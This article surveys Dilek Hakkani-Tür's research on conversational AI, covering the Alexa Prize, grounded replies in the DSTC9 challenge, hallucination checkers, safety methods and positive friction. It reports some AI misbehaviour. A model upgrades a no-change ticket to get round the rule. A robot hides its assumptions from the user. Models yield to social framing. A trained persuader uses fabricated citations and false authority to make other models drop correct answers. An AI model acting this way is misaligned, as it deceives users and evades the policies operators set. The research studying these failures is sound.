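# Dilek Hakkani-Tür's work on safe and grounded conversational AI

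## Her career and her account of what can go wrong in conversational AI

Dilek Hakkani-Tür is a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She works on conversational AI, which is software that holds a dialogue with a person in speech or writing. Examples include voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and the chatbots that companies now build on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, which allows it to write replies. For most of her career, the hard part was getting conversational systems to understand a request at all. LLMs made this much easier, but they also introduced the problems her recent talks focus on, which are fluent mistakes that are hard to spot and systems that a user can talk out of a correct answer.

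According to *Dilek Hakkani-Tur*, her official biography from the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, she earned her first degree at Middle East Technical University in 1994 and her PhD at Bilkent University in 2000. She then worked at AT&T Labs-Research (2001–2005), the International Computer Science Institute (2006–2010), Microsoft Research (2010–2016), Google Research, where she led a dialogue team (2016–2018), and Amazon Alexa AI (2018–2023). *Announcing ICLR 2023 Keynote Speakers*, by Kim, Nickel and colleagues, gave her affiliation that year as "stealth AI startup", which does not appear in her later biographies. She became a professor at Illinois in 2023. The next year she founded the ConvAI@UIUC Lab with Gokhan Tur, who had worked on Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant and Alexa. The lab's funders include the US defence research agency DARPA, Amazon and Microsoft, and she remains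 affiliated with Amazon as an "Amazon Scholar".

### How a classic dialogue system works

Researchers divide conversational AI by what the user wants. Open-domain dialogue can cover any subject and has no set task. Task-oriented dialogue is meant to get something done, such as booking a hotel, and is easier to break into parts.

Suppose someone tells a booking service, "I want a cheap hotel in the north." If the request is spoken, a speech recogniser turns the sound into words. A language-understanding module then identifies the intent, which is the kind of task the person wants done, in this case finding a hotel. It also fills slots, which are the details the task needs, such as the hotel's area or price. It does this mostly by labelling words. It labels "cheap" as *price* and "north" as *area*, and gives "I want a" a label that means no slot.

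The results go into the dialogue state, the system's running record of the slots and values the user has asked for. This record becomes useful on the second turn, when the user adds "actually, make it the south" and the tracker has to change the area but keep the price. Next, the policy reads the state, checks the hotel database and chooses an action. If a dozen hotels match, a sensible action is to ask about another slot, such as parking. If one matches, the policy can offer it. A language generator then turns the action into a sentence, such as "Do you need parking?" A diagram in slides by Caverlee (2022) shows the same steps for a restaurant. A request for Chinese food becomes an intent plus a food slot, the policy picks the action "ask for the area", and the user hears "Which area do you prefer?"

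Such a system is narrow and tedious to extend, and mistakes in early steps carry over to later ones. But an engineer can inspect the state to see where the system lost "north". The policy can also take only the actions on its list, so a hotel bot with no refund action cannot grant a refund.

### Spoken language understanding, before and after LLMs

Hakkani-Tür made her name in the second link of that chain. When the Association for Computational Linguistics elected her a fellow, its committee cited spoken language understanding among her contributions, as Adams (2024), in *CS professor Dilek Hakkani-Tür named 2024 ACL Fellow*, reported. Early statistical work treated the problem as a guess about meaning. In the notation that Tur (2018) used in a history of the field, the system receives words *W* and looks for the most probable meaning *M*:

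$$\arg\max_M P(M \mid W) = \arg\max_M P(W \mid M)\,P(M)$$

The right-hand side multiplies how likely a person with meaning *M* is to use those words by how common that meaning is. For years, researchers built one model to guess the intent and another to label the slots, which wastes information. The word "north" is probably an area if the user wants a hotel, but it may be part of a title if the user wants a song. A joint model learns both tasks in one network, so evidence for either can help the other. Tur listed a 2016 system by Hakkani-Tür and colleagues among the early joint models. It used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence from both ends, so the label for "north" can depend on the words after it as well as those before.

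Labelled examples were the other bottleneck, since somebody has to mark up every sentence by hand. *Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2025), a tutorial that covers the history of voice assistants, includes two of her attempts to get round this by using the web. One, from 2011, drew on query-click data, the record of which pages people open after a search. The other, from 2012 with Larry Heck, drew on the semantic web, a body of facts published in a form that machines can read. (Her still earlier work on active learning, where the system picks which examples people should label, has the same motive.)

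An LLM can replace nearly the whole chain. One model reads the conversation, decides what to do, calls the hotel database as a tool and writes the reply. Developers steer it with written instructions or by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a chosen task. Acikgoz, Hakkani-Tür and Tur called this a paradigm shift in their 2025 *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* column, *Conversational Agents in the Era of Large Language Models*. The old policy chose from a list of permitted actions, so it had no way to produce a forbidden reply. The LLM has no such list, and an instruction in its prompt only makes a forbidden reply less likely.

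### The Alexa Prize

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize on September 26, 2016, according to *Conversational AI* (2018), an account of the competition's first year. The competition gave university teams an unusual chance to test conversational systems on the public. Its SocialBot challenge asked each team for an open-domain bot that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Hakkani-Tür joined Amazon in 2018. She and 21 co-authors wrote *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018), the report on that year's round, and she alone wrote the overview of the fourth round in 2021.

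Customers in the United States who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of eight bots without learning which university had built it. They could leave at any time, and Alexa then asked how they felt about speaking with that bot again. The answer became a score from 1 to 5. In most bots, separate modules for topics such as films, sport or news each produced a possible reply, and a ranking model selected one. When the speech recogniser's output seemed uncertain, a bot called Gunrock looked for words that sound alike and substituted whichever fitted the topic. Fantom's team stored past utterances in a graph whose links led to suitable answers, so each conversation followed a path through the graph.

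Live ratings averaged 3.61. The median conversation lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds, almost double the length at the start of the 2018 round but far short of 20 minutes.

The ratings mostly measured whether people enjoyed themselves. Amazon knew this was a limited measure, so it also had annotators go through about 15,000 conversations turn by turn and answer five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply was comprehensible, on topic or interesting. One of the five was about "incorrectness", but Khatri and colleagues defined an incorrect reply as an irrelevant or inappropriate one because they considered correctness hard to judge in open conversation. A bot could therefore say something false about a baseball player without scoring lower on any of these measures, as long as it kept the listener interested.

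Offensive replies received much more attention. They were an obvious risk because many teams drew material from Reddit and Twitter. In the first year, Amazon's own staff handled the detection of offensive speech. In 2018 they also gave the teams a classifier for sensitive content, which included profanity, hate speech, sexual content and violence. To train it, they ranked internet forums by how often words from a list of about 800 offensive words appeared in them. A second classifier, trained on toxic comments from Wikipedia, then selected the comments it could sort with high confidence, 10 million sensitive and 10 million harmless, and the final model was trained on those. This method avoids labeling 20 million comments by hand, but it handles poorly some of the difficulties the team itself listed. A remark can be innocuous alone and offensive in context, or offensive in only one culture.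 Word lists miss such cases and high-confidence sampling tends to skip them, so the final model would have seen few.

Several teams adopted Amazon's classifier, and others added a profanity check just before the bot spoke. The Alana team also checked for abuse from users, and had the bot change the subject when it detected any. Amazon's main procedural safeguard was a staged release. Its employees talked to the 2018 bots for five weeks before the public could, and in a later TaskBot round the bots had to pass testing and certification before employees could talk to them.

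*Alexa, Let's Work Together* (Gottardi, Ipek and colleagues, 2022), whose 30 authors include Hakkani-Tür, introduced the TaskBot challenge, which moved from chat to practical help. UC Santa Barbara reported that each team received a $250,000 research grant and the winner a further $500,000. The bots talked people through recipes and home repairs, with pictures and video on devices that had a screen. The first winner, *GRILLBot*, received an average customer rating of 3.86 out of 5 over eleven days in May 2022. Mistakes in this kind of help can matter more than mistakes in a chat about films, because wrong advice about a power drill can hurt somebody.

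The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science credits Hakkani-Tür with designing SimBot, the third challenge, which concerned assistants that carry out physical tasks. She had already worked on *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for such assistants. It contains more than 3,000 dialogues in which two people complete household chores in a simulated home. The Commander knows what has to be done, and the Follower has to do it and can ask questions. The dialogues therefore show people resolving ambiguity and correcting each other's mistakes, which a log of instructions would leave out.

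### What she has said can go wrong

In 2023 she gave an invited talk, *Dialogue Research in the Era of LLMs*, at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In her abstract, she credited LLMs with coherent replies to any request but named four limitations: hallucination, bias, difficulty in generalising to specific policies, and lack of interpretability.

In the hotel example, hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's source does not support, such as a promise of free parking at a hotel that has none. Bias might mean that the model recommends different districts to customers with different names. A specific policy is the hotel's own rule on, say, cancellations, which the model never saw in training and may replace with whatever hotels usually do. Without interpretability, nobody can inspect a dialogue state to find out why the model responded as it did. Only hallucination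 and bias are faults in what the model learned from text; the old architecture provided specific policies and interpretability with almost no extra work. The remedies she listed in 2023 were mostly forms of knowledge grounding, which means basing a reply on a retrieved or supplied text instead of on the model's memory alone. In principle, grounding addresses hallucination well enough, but it does much less for bias.

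She returned to the subject in February 2024 with a keynote called "Challenges for Conversational AI in the Era of LLM", at a symposium on generative AI and public discourse held by Columbia Engineering and the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the following year's magazine column, Acikgoz and colleagues listed policy following, personalisation, evaluation and the handling of long conversations, and added over-reliance, in which users accept a system's output even when it is wrong. Over-reliance is a user behaviour, whereas every item on the 2023 list was a defect of the model. A more accurate model could well make it worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

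In a February talk, *Towards Accountable Conversational Agents for Task Completion*, Hakkani-Tür (2026) asked whether interaction with the user would improve task success and also reduce over-reliance. Her example was a household robot told to make a salad. It quickly fetches and chops lettuce and tomatoes, then announces that it has finished, without telling the user about several assumptions it made. Her group's method, ReSpAct, adds "speak" to the actions an agent can choose. On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 80% to 85% with GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 67% with Llama 3.1-405B. The agents also took fewer actions over 134 unseen tasks, 2,301 compared with 3,533. These figures show improved task success, but not whether people trusted the system more wisely. Positive friction, a deliberate pause, question or explanation that makes the user or the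 system reconsider, addresses that problem directly.

The same talk included an example of the policy problem. A customer wants to change a ticket of a type that does not allow changes. The model upgrades the ticket first and then changes it. Hakkani-Tür asked on the slide, "Known trick? Do we want this?" It is reasonable to be unsure, because a helpful human agent might do the same, and the airline might be pleased or angry. The rule as written does not settle the question, and a benchmark that marks the answer right or wrong hides the disagreement.

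By August 2026 her emphasis had moved to conversation itself as a source of risk. In the abstract of her keynote at SIGDIAL, the main conference on dialogue research, she wrote that safety vulnerabilities "tend to amplify in multi-turn conversational settings" (SIGDIAL, *Keynote Speaker*, 2026). In her slides, *Towards Safe and Self-Evolving Conversational Agents* (2026), she added that users can steer agents towards harmful behaviour by talking to them, and presented two lines of her group's work as evidence.

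DialDefer, led by Parisa Rabbani, tests whether a model judges a claim differently when a person makes it. In her example, someone is publishing a friend's private details, and the advice is to "just block and ignore" them. When asked whether this is the correct answer, the model answers no, because the friend should document and report it. When "Speaker 2" gives the same advice in a short dialogue and the model is asked whether Speaker 2 is correct, it answers yes. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this shift. If the dialogue format makes a model agree more often, it might gain ten points of accuracy on correct claims and lose ten on incorrect ones, leaving its average unchanged. The group's score reveals the shift by subtracting the second change from the first, which gives 10 − (−10) = 20.

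The other line of research, led by Nimet Beyza Bozdag, has one model try to persuade another. The target rates its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 as the conversation proceeds. In a later experiment, the group used reinforcement learning to train a persuader to make a target abandon a correct answer after a single message. Its success rate against the model it trained on rose from 24% to 94%. It also improved against models it had not trained on, by 72 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 24 on GPT-4o-mini. It learned to use fabricated citations, false authority and confident misstatement. These targets are small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

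This evidence only partly supports the keynote's claim that danger compounds over many turns. In the persuasion dialogues, agreement usually rose as the conversation went on. But the same slides show influence peaking in the first and second turns, the trained persuader needed only one message, and the DialDefer example is two lines long. The evidence better supports the claim that social pressure influences these models, and does so quickly. Hakkani-Tür herself concludes only that agents should "stick to their values/knowledge/policies under social framing and under persuasive pressure". No statement by her on catastrophic risk, superintelligence or AI regulation was found.

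Testing whether an agent holds firm takes many conversations, and real users are expensive, so researchers increasingly use another LLM to simulate the user. She also counts user simulation among the unsolved problems. When her group reviewed 52 conversations by hand, a third of the faults they found in the simulated users involved forgetting part of their goal, and nearly a quarter involved contradicting it. In a separate comparison, a simple classifier told descriptions of real and simulated behaviour apart at least 90% of the time. An agent that follows its rules with such simulated users has been tested on behaviour that differs from that of its customers.

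## Grounding replies in written sources

Most of the remedies Hakkani-Tür listed in her 2023 talk were forms of knowledge grounding, which her teams at Amazon had been working on for about four years. Grounding is difficult because the system has to find the right text, the model may stray from it, and the text itself may be wrong. The Amazon papers made real progress on finding the right text, but much less on detecting when a model strays from it, and they mostly did not address errors in the text.

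### Topical-Chat

To train a model to talk from written sources, researchers need examples of people doing it. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2019) collected these examples for *Topical-Chat* by pairing crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, giving each some reading material, and asking them to chat about it for at least 20 turns. Hakkani-Tür is the last of the paper's eight authors.

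The team chose 300 popular people and things that users had mentioned in Alexa Prize chats, across eight topics: fashion, politics, books, sports, music, movies, science and technology, and general entertainment. Each pair's reading combined Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from Reddit and, usually, a *Washington Post* article. Some pairs received identical material. In others, both partners had the same article but different fun facts, or one had a fuller Wikipedia text. Unequal reading let each partner teach the other something, as in ordinary conversation, whereas earlier datasets had often cast one person as the expert and the other as the learner.

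The resulting dataset contained 11,319 conversations and 248,014 messages. A separate competition later tested its chatbots on this dataset. The competition's organisers knew of no larger open-domain dataset of its kind, according to *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022).

In the paper's sample conversation, two workers move from planets to Star Wars, and one remarks that the earth "will be helium free by the end of the 21st century". This was probably one of the Reddit facts. Forecasts about helium are much less certain than that, but a model trained on the dataset learns to repeat such claims as fact.

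The team's own models were small Transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs. For each turn, a program picked one sentence from the reading set, and the network wrote a reply from that sentence and the recent conversation. The program picked the sentence $\hat{k}$ by comparing every candidate $k_i$ with a reply $x$:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k_i} \frac{x \cdot k_i}{\|x\|\,\|k_i\|}$$

Each text is a list of word weights, with rarer words counting for more, so the fraction is largest when two texts share many distinctive words. But $x$ is the reply the human worker actually wrote, so the program uses that reply to choose the source, which no live system can do. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged this and called selection without the true reply "an open problem". Their results therefore show how well a model writes when given the right sentence.

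In 2019 the answer was "not very well". Two people rated each reply to 150 conversation snippets:

| Writer of the reply | Comprehensible | On topic | Use of the source (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99% | 93% | 1.92 |
| Model without a source | 87% | 60% | 0.08 |
| Model with a source | 78% | 69% | 0.63 |
| Model with a source, first trained on books | 71% | 66% | 0.80 |

The source made replies more relevant but harder to understand, presumably because the network was too small to fit facts into sentences well. The raters also judged whether the replies were interesting, but were not asked whether they were true. They disagreed so much about which replies were interesting that the team left those scores out.

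### Answering what the booking database cannot

Grounding has a more practical use in task-oriented dialogue. A hotel database has fields for area and price but probably not for whether dogs are allowed, while the hotel's web page includes that information. In *Beyond Domain APIs*, Kim, Eric and colleagues (2020) made answering such questions a research task. The task then became a track of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9), and Kim, Eric and colleagues (2021) described the track in an overview with the same main title as the earlier paper. Hakkani-Tür is the last author of both papers.

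In the 2020 paper's example, a user books a train to Cambridge, asks whether a dog can come along, and then asks for a hotel in the south of the city. The system offers the Lensfield and the Gonville, and the user asks, "Do either of them allow to stay with my dog?"

In the first step, detection, a classifier decides whether the database can handle a turn, such as "a place to stay in the South", or whether the system needs written sources, as it does for the dog question.

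In the second step, selection, the system scores entries from the frequently asked questions (FAQ) pages against the whole conversation, because the wording of the question alone is not enough. When the user asked almost the same question about the train, the right entry was the railway's limit of 20 pounds per pet. Now two entries are relevant: the Gonville permits pets, though charges may apply, and the Lensfield does not allow them.

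In the third step, a language model writes the reply from the conversation and the selected entries. The reference answer, written by a crowd worker, is "You could stay with your dog at Gonville with a fee." Even this answer is slightly inaccurate, because it presents a possible fee as definite.

The 2020 experiments with GPT-2, an early, small LLM from OpenAI, show that the third step can go wrong. Raters compared replies from a model that had the right entry with replies from one that had no entry. They judged the grounded model more accurate in 23% of cases and less accurate in 17%, and the rest were ties. Kim and colleagues concluded that the entries needed more variety, because a model could do well by memorising facts from its training data. One restaurant took MasterCard and Visa with a $20 minimum, but the ungrounded model told the customer that "all major credit cards are accepted".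 This is the problem with specific policies that Hakkani-Tür described in 2023. Having the entry did not always help either, as the grounded model replied "Yes it does" when its entry listed only street parking.

In the competition, 24 teams submitted 105 entries. The organisers added test conversations about San Francisco, which the training data did not cover, to see whether the systems could handle unfamiliar material.

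| Step | Organisers' baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (F-measure) | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Selection (right entry ranked first) | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Reply (human rating of accuracy, 1–5) | 3.72 | 4.39 |

Replies written by people scored 4.59 for accuracy. The F-measure in the first row combines the share of flagged turns that needed a written source with the share of turns needing one that the system flagged.

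The scoring for the later steps included the errors of the first. Let $s(x)$ be a system's score for selection, or for the reply, on a single turn $x$. The organisers added up $s(x)$ over the correctly flagged turns only, and then divided by two different totals:

$$S_p = \frac{\sum s(x)}{\text{turns flagged}}, \qquad S_r = \frac{\sum s(x)}{\text{turns needing a source}}, \qquad S_f = \frac{2\,S_p\,S_r}{S_p + S_r}$$

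Suppose 100 questions need a source, and the detector flags 100 turns, 90 of them correctly. If the selector picks the right entry for 81 of those 90, its final score is 0.81, even though it was right on 90% of the questions the detector found.

Detection errors therefore limit how well a system can score on the later steps. Team 19, which won, could have scored at most 98.9% on selection after its detection errors, and it scored 92.4%. It lost about one point to detection and more than six to choosing the wrong entry. Team 3 finished second, although it scored slightly higher on detection and its replies matched the reference wording more closely on most measures. In their 2021 overview, Kim and colleagues found that a system's rank on selection was the best predictor of its final human ranking, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for detection and 0.65 for word overlap in the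 replies.

A selection error is also the worst kind for the user. A guest whose question the system misses will probably notice and ask again. But if the guest asks whether the Lensfield allows dogs and the system picks the Gonville's entry, the reply is fluent and comes from a real source, so the guest may not notice the mistake and may arrive with a dog at a hotel that will turn them away.

The next challenge, DSTC10, kept the three steps but made the input messier. *How Robust r u?* (2021) used spoken conversations, including the speech recogniser's mistakes. In one example, the system had to match "can you tell me how much parking coast" to the entry on parking costs at a particular hotel.

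### Faithful replies and true replies

The DSTC9 raters judged accuracy by comparing each reply with the FAQ entry, so their scores measure faithfulness to the source, not whether the source was true. *Rome was built in 1776* (Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), again with Hakkani-Tür as last author, makes this distinction explicit. It calls a reply factually consistent if it accurately reflects the text the model received, and factually correct if it is accurate about the world.

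Their example is a passage that names the "Big Four" of men's tennis as Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and Murray. The reply "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four" is consistent with it. A reply that places Djokovic among the world's top ten players is true but counts as a hallucination, because the passage contains no rankings. A reply can also be faithful to its source and still be false. If the Gonville banned dogs last week but hasn't updated its web page, a bot that relies on the page will give the wrong answer.

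The study covers only consistency and leaves correctness for later work. The team generated 3,600 replies using four sizes of GPT-2, three ways of supplying a passage and three ways of choosing words. Raters first removed the irrelevant replies, along with the third of the relevant ones that had nothing to check, such as opinions and small talk. Three people then judged whether each of the remaining 1,869 replies was consistent with its passage.

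The largest GPT-2 hallucinated in 3–8% of replies when it was given the passage a person had picked for that conversation, and in 18–35% when a search program picked from 21 million Wikipedia passages. The raters agreed only slightly, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the gap is large and fits the lesson of DSTC9 that many errors arise when the system chooses the source.

The team also built an automatic checker by training BERT, a small language model, to label replies as consistent or inconsistent with a given passage. About 69,000 consistent examples came from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a set of conversations in which one person writes from a chosen Wikipedia sentence. The team created about 319,000 inconsistent examples by pairing replies with unrelated passages, inserting "not", or swapping names and dates. One swap changed the year commercial internet traffic became legal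 from 1995 to 1971.

For the test, three in-house annotators, who agreed far better than the crowd had, labelled 584 fresh replies. Neither the checker nor an existing model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could safely decide which replies reach a user. The checker passed 99.8% of the consistent replies but caught only 4.6% of the inconsistent ones. Santhanam and colleagues describe its performance as reasonable, but its F-measure of 88% on consistent replies is about what a checker would score by approving every reply. The existing model caught 93% of the inconsistent replies but rejected more than half of the consistent ones, partly because no passage supports a remark like "I love Pecan pie".

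The manufactured errors were probably too crude. The checker flagged a reply that dated a candy shop to the late 1800s when the passage gave no date, but it missed a reply that dated the film *Taxi* to 2005. The passage gave 2004 for *Taxi* and 2005 for a different film, so every word of the error had some support in the source. Human readers would also be most likely to miss this sort of mistake.

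### When the sources disagree

In *What do others think?*, Zhao, Gella and colleagues (2023), again with Hakkani-Tür as last author, extended the DSTC9 task to customer reviews. A hotel has a single pet policy, but its guests may disagree about its wifi. The team collected 19,696 questions about 143 hotels and restaurants, each with ten reviews. Crowd workers wrote the reviews to express opinions the team had assigned, so real reviews are likely to be longer and messier.

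Selection is harder with reviews because the system has to find every relevant sentence. Finding the praise but missing the complaints would change the answer. The reply then has to convey how opinions are divided. In one example, a user asks whether the hotel Cityroomz has strong water pressure in the shower, and the system finds five reviews, all of them complaints. A person answered that guests "consistently complain". GPT-2 replied that reviews were mixed and that some guests found the pressure "very good", while BART's reply mentioned one satisfied guest who did not appear in the reviews.

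Both models were given the right reviews, but they had apparently learned to imitate typical review summaries, which tend to be balanced. To counter this, the team used a separate program to judge the sentiment of each review sentence and add a blunt restatement, so that "The ambience was so fun" gained the words "ambience is great". With these additions, BART correctly reported many complaints about the showers. Its average rating for conveying sentiment rose from 3.56 to 3.80, while human replies scored 4.50. BART's replies already suited the conversation almost as well as human replies, scoring 4.55 against 4.70, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that the balance of opinion was wrong.

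Zhao and colleagues also tried a system trained on the older FAQ data, but it tended to copy a single review. Copying one source works for a pet policy, but a reply can be faithful to one glowing review and still mislead if the other nine are complaints. For opinions, then, a faithful reply has to reflect the whole set. Even such a reply can be wrong, since reviews can be fake or out of date. The method also does not resolve factual conflicts, such as when a web page says dogs are allowed but a guest reports that the front desk refused one. Telling the user about both would be sensible, but the study did not test such cases.

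### Where things stand

These results are dated, since GPT-2 and BERT are tiny by current standards. Finding a pet policy among a few hundred FAQ entries should be easy for a leading model of late 2026. But how much a model knows is separate from what it does when it has no answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the firm's test of factual knowledge, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model says it doesn't know or guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

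Hakkani-Tür's more recent work in this area uses much harder questions than those about hotel policies. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui et al., 2025) draws on Ask Extension, a service through which the American public sends questions about plants and pests to agricultural experts. Hakkani-Tür is the sixth of seven authors, and her ConvAI@UIUC Lab lists it as a NeurIPS 2025 paper. The team filtered 218,000 exchanges down to about 35,000, covering more than 7,000 plants, pests and diseases. The model being tested receives the user's question and photographs, and three other language models grade its answer against the expert's.

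GPT-4.1, the best of 22 models, identified the plant, pest or disease correctly in 43.9% of cases. The best model with downloadable weights reached 29.8%. GPT-4.1 did better on questions about how to manage a problem, scoring 3.24 out of 4 for accuracy. Telling the models where and when the user had taken the photograph barely helped, adding 1.6 points for GPT-4.1, although an expert would use both facts to rule out species. Fine-tuning a small model raised its accuracy from 22.3% to 28.4% on species it had seen in training, but not on unseen species. The models had no reference text to work from, and Dongre and colleagues suggest retrieval, a form of grounding, as one remedy for rare species.

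The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The questions come mostly from home gardeners and small farms, and the study did not test the models in conversations with live users.

A second part of the test is a much harder version of the detection step from DSTC9. The model reads a conversation and must decide whether it has enough information to answer or should ask the gardener a question first. GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time, or 65.5% when told to reason step by step. A simple statistical classifier trained for the task reached about 70%. Its accuracy rose to 89% when the researchers also gave it a list of what was known and what was missing, so most of the difficulty lies in noticing what the gardener has left out.

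## Preventing harmful replies and misplaced trust

A reply can match its source and still be something a company wouldn't want its assistant to say. During the Alexa Prize, Amazon handled this mostly with classifiers that blocked offensive text. But classifiers can't write a better reply, and they need new training data whenever users find a new way to provoke the bot. Two papers from Hakkani-Tür's last years at Amazon describe attempts to steer the model towards a good reply instead. Her later work at Illinois focuses more on users who believe replies they should question.

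### Borrowing from safe conversations

In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) relied on a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt without further training. Their examples came from ProsocialDialog, a dataset of conversations in which one person says something offensive or unethical and the other objects constructively.

When a user says something unsafe, a search program compares the conversation with 42,000 of these examples and picks the closest, usually ten. The system puts them at the top of the prompt, best match first, followed by the live conversation, and the model writes the next line. If the user makes a sexist remark, the prompt will therefore include conversations in which somebody answered a sexist remark well. If users discover a new kind of provocation after launch, a developer can add a few good answers to the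 pool without retraining anything.

The team mainly tested OPT, Meta's family of open models. On DiaSafety, a set of remarks that tend to provoke bad replies, a separate safety classifier rated 57.8% of a mid-sized OPT model's replies safe. Giving the model ten retrieved examples raised that share to 77.6%, while fine-tuning it on safe replies raised it to 74.2%. Director, which makes toxic words less likely as the model writes, reached 79.8%, but its replies were dull. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose Director's replies 43% of the time and the retrieval method's 69%.

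Even examples chosen at random made replies safer, and on DiaSafety a simple word-matching search did not clearly beat choosing at random. Some of the benefit probably comes from the examples' tone, whatever their subject.

People also compared a larger OPT model with and without the examples. The figures show how often they preferred each version, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Source of the unsafe remarks | Version | More prosocial | More engaging | More coherent |
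|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog | With examples | 71% | 35% | 54% |
| ProsocialDialog | Without | 9% | 46% | 14% |
| DiaSafety | With examples | 57% | 54% | 50% |
| DiaSafety | Without | 14% | 27% | 17% |

Meade and colleagues' conclusion that safer replies were no less engaging holds for DiaSafety but not for ProsocialDialog, where raters found the plain model more engaging. The DiaSafety result is more informative because the examples did not come from that dataset.

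One exchange shows how coarse a "safe" label can be. A user claims that the Chinese will cheat whenever they can. The plain model replies that this is racist, then adds that Indians and Koreans are just as bad. With the examples, the model replies that "the Chinese are not all cheaters", but also suggests the cheating would stop if the user were less negative. The second reply is better, but it still partly accepts the insult. The study covered only toxicity and only conversations of up to two exchanges.

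### Rules written by developers

An example shows a model a good answer but not what the developer wants. *DialGuide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses written rules for this, each with a condition and an instruction. A rule might read, "If the user mentions learning a musical instrument, ask what made them choose it." The team told its rule writers to prefer "a musical instrument" to "piano" so that one rule would cover many conversations. Developers can edit or delete a rule without retraining the model.

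The team split the problem into three tasks and collected human-written data for each:

- **Choosing a rule.** The system sees a conversation and the conditions of ten rules, about three of which are relevant. The best model placed 78% of the relevant rules in its top three. Plain word matching managed 31%.
- **Writing the reply.** Raters judged that a fine-tuned model followed a suitable rule 93% of the time, compared with 54% for a much larger OPT model that saw only three examples. When the fine-tuned model had to find its own rule, it still followed it 90% of the time.
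- **Checking compliance.** A separate model decided whether a reply obeyed its rule, with 91% accuracy. Accuracy fell only to 89% when the test included replies that people had minimally edited to break the rule.

DialGuide's compliance checker did far better than the consistency checker in *Rome was built in 1776*, which missed nearly all the inconsistent replies. The tasks differ, but DialGuide's training data probably helped. People wrote some of its violations, whereas a program generated the errors used to train the earlier checker.

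The rules made replies almost no safer. Raters judged 93.0% of the rule-guided replies safe, against 92.3% for a model trained on the same safe conversations without rules, a difference that means little with 100 test conversations. The benefit of the rules was that a developer could choose which safe reply the user got. This partly restores the control that the old dialogue policy offered, although a DialGuide model ignored its rule in roughly one reply out of ten.

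Both methods are now outdated. Developers in late 2026 write their rules directly into the prompt, and leading models follow them far more reliably than OPT did. It is harder to get a model to keep following them late in a long conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several turns. Performance was on average 39% lower when the tasks were spread over several turns. This is only indirect evidence about rule-following, because the models date from 2025 and piecing together a request is a slightly different skill from remembering a rule.

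In *When Attention Closes* (2026), Hakkani-Tür and five co-authors looked for the cause of such failures inside the network. According to a summary by ScienceToStartup, they analysed attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, and the internal representations that pass from layer to layer. If a model stops drawing on the start of the conversation, even a well-written safety rule placed there loses its effect.

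### Slowing the conversation down

A conversational system can reply politely, follow every rule, and still book the wrong restaurant. Whether the mistake does damage depends partly on whether the user notices it, and Hakkani-Tür has warned that users of fluent systems often accept what they are told.

İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, blame this partly on the way developers build and score dialogue systems. Many scoring schemes penalise every extra turn. People who rate replies for training usually see one at a time and tend to reject those that express uncertainty. A system trained this way learns to guess what the user meant and carry on, so the user never sees the guess. The team proposes positive friction, which means slowing the conversation on purpose. They concede that it may be unnecessary for the task and may annoy the user.

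They describe five types. A hotel bot can reveal an assumption ("I assume you mean the center of town"), pause to reflect, or repeat something it said earlier. It can also give more detail than the user asked for, such as by reading back the whole booking, or probe by asking a question. The types are hard to tell apart. When engineering students labelled the same conversations, the best-matched pair reached only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

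Hakkani-Tür is one of the nine authors. DARPA helped to fund the work through a programme called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT).

The team added instructions for three of the five types to two existing systems and measured how often each system completed its tasks. One system handled bookings from MultiWOZ, a large collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants and travel. The other did chores in ALFWorld, the simulated household that Hakkani-Tür's group also used for ReSpAct.

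| Friction added | MultiWOZ success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Revealing assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Probing | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

In MultiWOZ, the combination worked best, and the average conversation stayed at 4.8 turns. The friction mostly made individual turns fuller.

In ALFWorld, asking questions helped a great deal and cut the number of physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1, since an agent that asks where the mug is doesn't have to open every cupboard. But an agent that used all three types of remark did worse than one that said nothing. İnan and colleagues suspect that the simulator's step limit caused the drop, because every remark used up a step that the agent could have spent on the chore. If so, the drop is partly an artefact of the test, although real users' time is limited too.

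### A second check on the dialogue state

If too much friction does harm, the system needs a signal for when to use it. *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement inside the model as that signal. The work also had FACT funding, and Hakkani-Tür is the last author.

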